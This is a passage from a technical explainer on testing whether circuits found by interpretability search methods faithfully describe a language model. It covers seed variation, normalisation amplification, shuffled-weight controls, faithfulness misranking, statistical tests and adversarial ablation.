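The full model gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second name alone. Drori ran the search 100 times with the same settings, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, but many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had only the second rule.

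A loss below 0.15 implies a mean probability of at least 86% on the right pronoun, close to the full model's 89%, so the score did not distinguish the bad circuits from the good ones. New opposite-gender prompts would not have helped, because a mask that follows the wrong rule passes any held-out test drawn from the same template and could even beat the full model there. The test has to include prompts on which the candidate rules give different answers, so the researcher must first think of a plausible wrong rule.

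Running the search with many seeds shows how much the result depends on an arbitrary starting point. But two runs can return different nodes without either being wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for cases where two distinct circuits both keep the full model's accuracy to within a small tolerance ε. It measures their overlap as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 40 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/60, or one third. The tolerance limits only how far accuracy may fall, so a circuit that outperforms the full model counts as faithful under this definition.

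Redundancy can cause low overlap even when the search has not fitted the task metric. In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues describe a tiny transformer whose output is 1 if either of two heads is active. ACDC deletes the first head it tests, since the other is enough, and then keeps the second. Reversing the order would give a circuit that shares no heads with the first, though each would describe half of the same mechanism. Comparing how circuits from different seeds behave on new kinds of prompts is therefore more informative than counting the nodes they share.

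### When matching the full model is not enough

The bad IOI circuits came from a search that rewarded the task score. Rewarding circuits for matching the full model instead may not prevent the problem. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, used such a search and still found large differences between seeds.

One study fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and froze it. It then trained masks over the model's heads and MLP blocks to minimise KL divergence from the full model, using mean ablation. Across 12 random seeds, every subnetwork with half of the components removed scored within about three percentage points of the full model on MNLI.

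The researchers then tested the subnetworks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shared words. "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The actor ran". On the "if" sentences, accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% across the seeds.

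| | Swapped subject and object | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Subnetwork 5 gained 17 points over the full model on the "if" sentences but lost 67 points on the swapped sentences, so it has not become better at judging what follows from what. Someone who tested only the "if" sentences might wrongly conclude that pruning had removed interference. The subnetwork has not simply become more reluctant to say that one sentence follows from another either, since that would have raised its accuracy on both kinds of sentence.

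Sparser subnetworks did worse on HANS. Those with 70% of the components removed still scored 74–76% on MNLI, compared with 83.3% for the full model, but failed almost completely on nearly every kind of HANS sentence. If a search found only one such subnetwork, that subnetwork would look like a compact explanation of most of the model's performance.

Keeping only the components that every seed selects would have been a mistake in this case. Nine heads appeared in all the MNLI subnetworks, including the ones that failed on HANS, and four of them attend mainly to words that the two sentences share. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core because they compute shallow features that don't generalise by themselves.

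The full model still needs these heads. Ablating three of the nine lowered its accuracy on the swapped sentences from 86.7% to 3.6%, while its MNLI accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The researchers conclude that other heads build on the core's output to reach the right answer. They found similar patterns in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that much larger models may generalise differently.

### Amplification by the final normalisation

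Removing components usually shrinks the final residual stream, so dividing the stream by its size ρ leaves whatever remains larger than it would be in the full model. Drori found that the final stream was smaller in pruned models, and suggests that this lets a circuit do well with only a small part of the full model's signal.

In this invented example, the normalisation alone makes a circuit outperform its model. "Signal" is the part of the stream that favours the right answer over the wrong one. The rest of the stream is at right angles to the signal and favours neither answer.

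| | Signal | Size of the rest | ρ used | Signal after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 20 | √(4² + 20²) = 20.4 | 0.20 |
| Circuit | 1 | 2 | √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Circuit with the full model's ρ | 1 | 2 | 20.4 | 0.05 |

The circuit has only a quarter of the signal, yet its logit difference is 228% of the full model's, even though no component in the example writes against the right answer. If a researcher restored the omitted components to this circuit, many would lower its score just by making the stream larger, and they would look as if they opposed the right answer. Researchers can help avoid this error by checking what a component writes along the direction that separates the answers.

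To prevent the amplification, Drori froze the normalisation, which means running the full model on each batch of prompts, saving the values by which its normalisation layers divide, and using the same values in the circuit. With the normalisation frozen during the search, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach a given loss, which suggests that the smaller circuits had depended a good deal on amplification.

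Freezing had a mixed effect on generalisation. The resulting circuits did better on same-gender IOI prompts in the larger of two sparse models (3,072 residual-stream channels) but worse in the smaller (1,024 channels). Drori tuned the search settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 seeds, so a lucky or unlucky choice could explain the difference. Drori still thinks that freezing is the right way to prune, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

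Checking an existing circuit takes less compute. We can recompute its score with the full model's saved values and see whether its advantage over the full model remains. The choice of ablation also matters, since zero ablation often shrinks the residual stream more than mean ablation does.

### Searching a network with shuffled weights

Another control keeps the real task, rather than substituting a nonsense one, but destroys the trained model's ability to do it, as Cao and colleagues did when they reset BERT's weights. Conmy and colleagues used a milder version to test circuit searches. They shuffled the entries of each head's query, key and value matrices, and the biases in each MLP block. This breaks the learned computation but keeps the typical size of the activations, so a search can't fail merely because the activations are unrealistically large or small.

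They then used three search methods to look for a subnetwork of the shuffled network whose output matched that of the original trained network. The task was induction, in which the model has seen "A B" earlier in the text and must predict B after the next A. All three methods matched the original output much more closely when they searched the trained network, so their results depended on something the network had learned.

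However, two of the methods also made progress on the shuffled network when they used zero ablation. One ranks heads by gradients. The other, subnetwork probing, learns a mask by gradient descent, and also made some progress with resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that both methods run a slightly higher risk of reporting a circuit where the model has none. The search in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* derives from subnetwork probing, and Drori ran it with zero ablation, so its success on the nonsense task is less surprising.

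When the methods instead optimized each task's own metric, the shuffled networks' scores barely changed with the number of connections kept. Since the search could not produce anything similar from shuffled weights, the IOI circuits whose logit differences exceeded 15 probably reflect something the trained model really does, but they overstate how strongly it does it.

The shuffled networks keep their trained embeddings, which can be enough for an easy task, such as part-of-speech tagging in Cao and colleagues' experiments. If a search succeeds on a shuffled network, repeating it with random embeddings will show how much the trained embeddings contributed.

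### What the replication leaves standing

Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning method. The tests show that the search can return small, readable circuits that misdescribe the full model, but they give little evidence about whether training sparse models is worthwhile. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search so that its circuits are faithful by that measure, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

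Later work avoids the mask search. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights in the OpenAI team's coding model and in a sparse and a dense model from Drori, with the ordinary model Pythia-70m as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in dense models. This supports sparse training, and the nonsense task doesn't undermine that support because no search chose which weights to remove. It doesn't validate the pruned circuits, though, since a weight with a clear meaning in the full model can still play a different role in a pruned circuit.

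### The order in which to run the tests

The cheapest tests use the circuit that the researcher already has, so they come first. The last three require new searches.

| Test | If the circuit or search fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rescore the circuit with frozen normalisation | Amplification produced the excess | Amplification is not the cause of the excess |
| 2. Compare activations and attention in circuit and full model | The circuit misdescribes the parts that changed | The kept parts carry similar information in both, though others may be missing |
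| 3. Score both on prompts where plausible rules disagree | The circuit follows a different rule from the model | The circuit does not rely on the wrong rules tested |
| 4. Repeat the search with many seeds | One run's circuit can't represent the model | The starting mask did not determine the behaviour |
| 5. Search for a nonsense task | The score is no evidence of a learned ability at that circuit size | The search can't reach this score for just any target |
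| 6. Search a network with shuffled weights | The search can build the behaviour without the learned computation | The score depends on something the model learned |

Different seeds can all produce the same wrong rule, so a pass on test 4 means little without test 3. A circuit can also pass tests 5 and 6 while following the wrong rule, because that rule may use features the model learned. Drori's bad IOI circuits probably do this, since they need to recognise the gender of a name.

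Some failures suggest a repair. If the circuit fails test 1, the researcher can repeat the search with the normalisation frozen throughout. If it fails test 3, they can add the prompts that exposed the failure to the search set, but they will need a new kind of prompt for the test, since the search can now fit the old one. If the search succeeds on the nonsense task with 30 nodes but fails with 10, a circuit of about 10 nodes is the better candidate, even if the larger one has a higher score.

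## Testing whether the circuit computes what the full model computes

If a circuit's accuracy is g percentage points higher than the full model's, the two give different answers on at least g percent of prompts, because matching answers are either both right or both wrong. For example, if the model gets 80 of 100 prompts right and the circuit gets 90, they must disagree on at least 10. They could disagree on as many as 30, because if each prompt has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, and the model makes 20 mistakes and the circuit 10.

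The accuracies therefore show only that the two agree on somewhere between 70% and 90% of prompts. The range can be even wider when the accuracies are equal. If both get 80% right, agreement could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. To find out whether a circuit reproduces the model, a researcher has to compare their answers prompt by prompt and count it as a success when the circuit repeats one of the model's mistakes.

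The docstring circuit's reported accuracy is 58%, against 56% for the model, so the two could give the same answer on anywhere from 14% to 98% of prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues measured agreement directly and found that the circuit gave the model's answer on only 34% of new prompts. They ablated connections, whereas the original test ablated whole components, so some of the disagreement may come from the stricter ablation.

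It helps to count agreement on the model's mistakes separately. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name, by whatever method, would agree with the model 99.3% of the time. In the 100-prompt example, a circuit that corrects 10 mistakes and changes nothing else agrees with the model on all 80 prompts the model got right, but on only 10 of the 20 it got wrong.

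A circuit and the full model can give the same answer even when the circuit's logit difference is larger. For a circuit like the hypothetical one with 133% of the full model's logit difference, a researcher should compare the two logit differences on each prompt as well as the answers.

### When a faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual faithfulness score favours the circuit that better reproduces the model's answers. They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained models (IOI, greater-than, docstring and completing acronyms) and ten small models built around known circuits. The comparison works as follows:

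1. Take two circuits of the same size for the same task.
2. Score both on 100 validation prompts by their KL divergence from the full model.
3. Run both on 100 other prompts, and count how often each gives the intact model's answer, mistakes included. This step always uses resample ablation, with values from three other prompts in turn.
4. Call the pair misranked if the score in step 2 prefers the circuit with lower agreement in step 3.

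They first made circuits by swapping some of a known circuit's components for components outside it, so that the results couldn't be due to a search method. Among the edited greater-than circuits, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when step 2 used resample ablation, 6.2% when it used mean ablation and 53.4% when it used zero ablation. But when they compared the published IOI circuit with its edited versions, zero ablation did better than mean ablation, with 3.9% of pairs misranked compared with 33.9%.

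They then compared circuits from four search methods, running each method 30 times per task. Edge-SP, the only one new here, learns a mask over connections by gradient descent. These are the misranking rates for the four tasks in pretrained models:

| Search method | Resample | Mean | Zero | Average agreement lost (resample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
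| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Changing the metric made little difference. With all four methods pooled under resample ablation, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

The last column suggests that many of these errors are minor. Most of the tasks have 100 test prompts and three sets of replacement values, so a loss of one point is about three answers out of 300. Some pairs might swap places on a new set of prompts. But Geng and colleagues counted ties as acceptable rankings, which lowers the error rates. The losses could be much larger under zero ablation, averaging 11.75 points for misranked Edge-SP circuits.

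### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors partly to what they call context distortion. When a researcher replaces the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it compute from altered inputs. In Drori's pronoun circuit, for example, one head could no longer locate the name. A circuit can then score well because its components happen to work with the replacement values, or badly because one of them relied on a signal that the researcher removed.

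To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. Each pair had an agreement gap of at least 0.5 points, and the score ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they randomly chose some receiving components, restored the intact model's signals on the omitted connections into those components, and checked whether KL divergence now ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 random selections per pair and counted a selection only if it reversed the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts.

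Restoration reversed 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 that came from resample ablation. In 60 cases, the smallest of the five restoration sizes tested was enough. It typically covered one receiving component and 17 connections.

The result is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit looks more faithful. It is weaker evidence that distortion made the original rankings wrong, because with 50 attempts a reversal could easily happen by chance. If each selection independently had a 10% probability of reversing a ranking for any reason, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. A useful control would run the same search on pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If those rankings reversed just as easily, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, not that restoring signals corrects them. The restored signals can also add information that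 the circuit wouldn't have computed, so Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnostic, not a new faithfulness score.

### Is the yardstick any better?

The held-out agreement test also uses ablation. The full model runs intact, while the circuit runs with activations outside it replaced by values from other prompts. The 53.4% figure for greater-than therefore compares zero ablation with resample ablation, taking resample ablation as the standard. On this measure, the two methods rank those circuits in nearly unrelated ways. Someone who trusted zero ablation could treat the same figure as evidence against resample ablation.

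Geng and colleagues also scored greater-than differently from the other tasks, by whether the circuit's year was late enough rather than whether it matched the model's year. A circuit that corrected the model's mistakes would therefore score better on this task, but a researcher testing whether an excess is faithful needs a measure that would score such a circuit lower.

The range of 13.2% to 24.4% avoids the first problem, because both steps used resample ablation. However, KL divergence and agreement can still conflict even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 51% and 49%, and circuit A gives them 49% and 51%. Circuit A has changed the answer, but its KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. On another prompt, the model gives 95% and 5%, and circuit B gives 75% and 25%. Circuit B keeps the answer, but its KL divergence is 0.14 nats. B scores better on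 agreement and A scores better on KL divergence, and it isn't obvious that A is the worse explanation. Researchers should report both measures and look closely at any circuit on which they conflict.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. The remaining tests are meant to examine the mechanism more directly, but each has its own drawback.

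### Statistical tests of a circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues developed tests for three ideals: the circuit should perform like the model, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task, and the circuit should contain nothing unnecessary.

The first test, equivalence, looks at how often the circuit outscores the model. If the two are interchangeable, each should come out ahead on about half of the prompts. With Δ as the circuit's score minus the model's on one prompt, the hypothesis under test is

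|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so a circuit passes unless the data show that it wins on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts. A circuit fails whether it wins on 5% of prompts or 95%, so this is one of the few standard tests that treat outperforming the full model as an error.

The second test, independence, knocks out the circuit and runs the rest of the network. The remaining network's scores should then be statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same prompts. The researchers measured the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffled one set many times to see how much dependence would arise by chance.

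The third test, minimality, removes one connection from the circuit and measures the change in score. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those paths. If removing a connection changes the score no more than removing a random one, that connection probably doesn't belong in the circuit.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Independence | Minimality |
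|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | passes | passes |
| IOI | 24% | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | 7% | fails | fails |
| Docstring | 10% | fails | unclear |

All four circuits fail the equivalence test. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal, because the main results list it as minimal but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections stand out from random ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on how closely each matched the model.

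These tests need little computing time, but they are easy to misread. The equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit meets the ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass because there wasn't enough data. A circuit that outscores the model on 8 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, because a circuit with a true rate of 60% would produce a result at least that lopsided about 18% of the time. A circuit that outscores the model on 80 of 100 prompts fails. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the gaps, so a circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

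Two gentler tests compare the circuit with random ones. In the first, the IOI and greater-than circuits were closer to the model than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections, so their scores aren't luck. The second measures the damage from knocking a circuit out. On the same two tasks, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not under zero ablation. Knocking out the whole model produces its output for the altered prompt, while knocking out only the circuit gives the other components a mixture of signals from two prompts, which probably pushes the score further off. Damage from a knockout is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality by itself.

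### Testing what each part carries

A mask shows which parts of the model matter but not what they do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed on the Alignment Forum in 2022, tests claims about what each part does. The researcher writes down what information each part is supposed to carry, then replaces its activation with one from another prompt, chosen at random from those that match on that information. If the claim is right, the swap should not affect performance on the task.

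On IOI, a researcher might claim that a certain head passes later heads only the position where the repeated name first appeared. To test this, they would replace the head's output with its output from another prompt, where a different name is repeated in the same positions. If the model then outputs the wrong name more often, the head was also carrying the name's identity. A full test makes such swaps for every part in the claim at once, and gives the parts that supposedly don't matter values from unrelated prompts.

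Producing the claim takes the most work, because a search that returns 40 connections doesn't supply one, and each new level of detail needs suitable pairs of prompts. The result also depends on how the researcher scores it. If the claim leaves out an opposing head, scrubbing removes that head's effect, and the scrubbed model can score 133%, just as the circuit did. A researcher who measured only how much performance survived would accept the claim. Comparing the scrubbed model's output with the original's on each prompt would reveal the omission.

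### Models with known mechanisms

Researchers can also test circuit methods on models whose mechanism is already known. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such models. Of these, 85 are ordinary-looking transformers trained to follow the same steps as short programs that a compiler had turned into transformers. The other model has six layers with four heads each and follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

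Training continued until each model passed two checks on all validation examples. When the researchers replaced a circuit component's value with its value from another input, the output had to change as the program specified. The same replacement in a component outside the circuit had to leave the output unchanged.

The ten small models in Geng and colleagues' study come from this collection and show why agreement isn't enough. The known circuits gave the intact model's answer on 97.3% to 100% of held-out cases. Circuits of the same size from EAP-IG did better on average in nine of the models and tied in the other, so a researcher who chose by agreement would often have preferred the searched circuit to the true one. The searched circuits weren't necessarily wrong, though. To run the known circuits in their framework, Geng and colleagues had to keep every connection leaving each component,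 which in one model turned 30 connections into 587, and a searched circuit that large could also include the essential connections.

InterpBench is less useful for studying why a subnetwork outperforms the full model. Training its models removes the influence of everything outside the circuit, so there should be little interference left for pruning to remove. A method could do well on these models and still handle opposing components badly in GPT-2 small.

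### Removing the omitted parts in other combinations

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. GPT-2 small has 118 heads outside the 26-head IOI circuit, so this is only one of the 2¹¹⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁵, sets of heads one could ablate. If those heads don't matter, ablating any set of them should not change the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build this requirement into a method for decomposing a model. They split the weight matrices of a small, 67-million-parameter language model into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter at each token. Those pieces should be enough to reproduce the model's output no matter which of the others are switched off, fully or partly.

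Any circuit that outscores its model fails this standard. Two of the permitted combinations are removing everything outside the circuit and removing nothing, which leaves the full model. These should give the same output, but their scores differ, so their outputs must differ too.

Nobody can test every combination, so researchers sample them. Stochastic ablation removes parts at random, as an earlier version of the method did. Adversarial ablation searches for the removals that do the most damage, and Bushnaq and colleagues train their decomposition to withstand these. To see the difference, suppose a circuit leaves out 40 heads, 20 of which add 0.1 each to the logit difference and 20 of which subtract 0.1 each.

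| Heads removed | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All 40 | 0 |
| Each with a probability of 50% | typically about 0.3 in either direction |
| The 20 that add | −2.0 |

The usual test shows no effect, random removal shows a small one, and the adversarial test shows a large one. If the model's logit difference is 3.0, the adversarial test reduces it by two thirds. But the 40 heads might only add small amounts of noise that normally cancel out, in which case it was reasonable to leave them out of the circuit.

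An adversary that can choose a new combination for every prompt is even more powerful. If it has access to the right answer, its choice of what to remove can depend on that answer, which adds information to the network that the omitted parts never had. Like a search for supermasks, an unrestricted adversary could assemble a new computation from the leftover parts and use it to override the output of a faithful circuit. The test would then measure what could be built from those parts rather than what the model does with them.

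A fairer adversarial test removes the same combination of omitted components on every prompt and limits how many combinations can be tried. For a circuit of whole heads, random removal is a good first step because it needs no search. A researcher can draw a few hundred random sets of the heads omitted from the circuit, remove each set separately, and plot the scores. If the scores fall into two clusters, one or two omitted heads are probably responsible for most of the difference.

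### Can different circuits reflect one mechanism?

In the tiny transformer with two interchangeable heads, two searches could return different parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether this also happens in language models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the next word. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared only 36.6% of the connections found in either one, and circuits from the same band shared only slightly more, 38.5%.

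Connections that ACDC had found for just one band also helped on the other bands, even though the circuits looked specialised. Adding them to the connections that appeared in all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as it did on the band they were found for. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

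A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected two mechanisms if they existed. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, and circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

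Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. The researchers replaced the model's internal state on a prompt from one band with its state on a prompt from another, and the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time in models above the smallest size. But this figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was often close to the last. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the swap could succeed even if the model used different methods for the two bands. Pairs of circuits were also either both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But two circuits that were each right 90% of the time would match in this way on 82% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated.

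Overlap can also mislead in the other direction. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using EAP-IG and a second attribution method, relevance patching. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did.

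They also recommend checking whether the circuit is consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on most examples of the task, and specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: share of each example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
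| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

With EAP-IG, circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific to any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing such a circuit can ruin performance on its task because nearly everything the model does depends on those parts. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied greatly from one example to the next. Relevance patching gave a similar contrast.

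When several searches produce circuits that outscore the model, a researcher can list the prompts on which each circuit's answer differs from the model's. If circuits that share few connections all correct the same mistakes, the likely cause is something they all leave out, and restoring it should bring the mistakes back. If each circuit corrects different mistakes, the gains probably come more from the individual searches than from a shared cause in the model.
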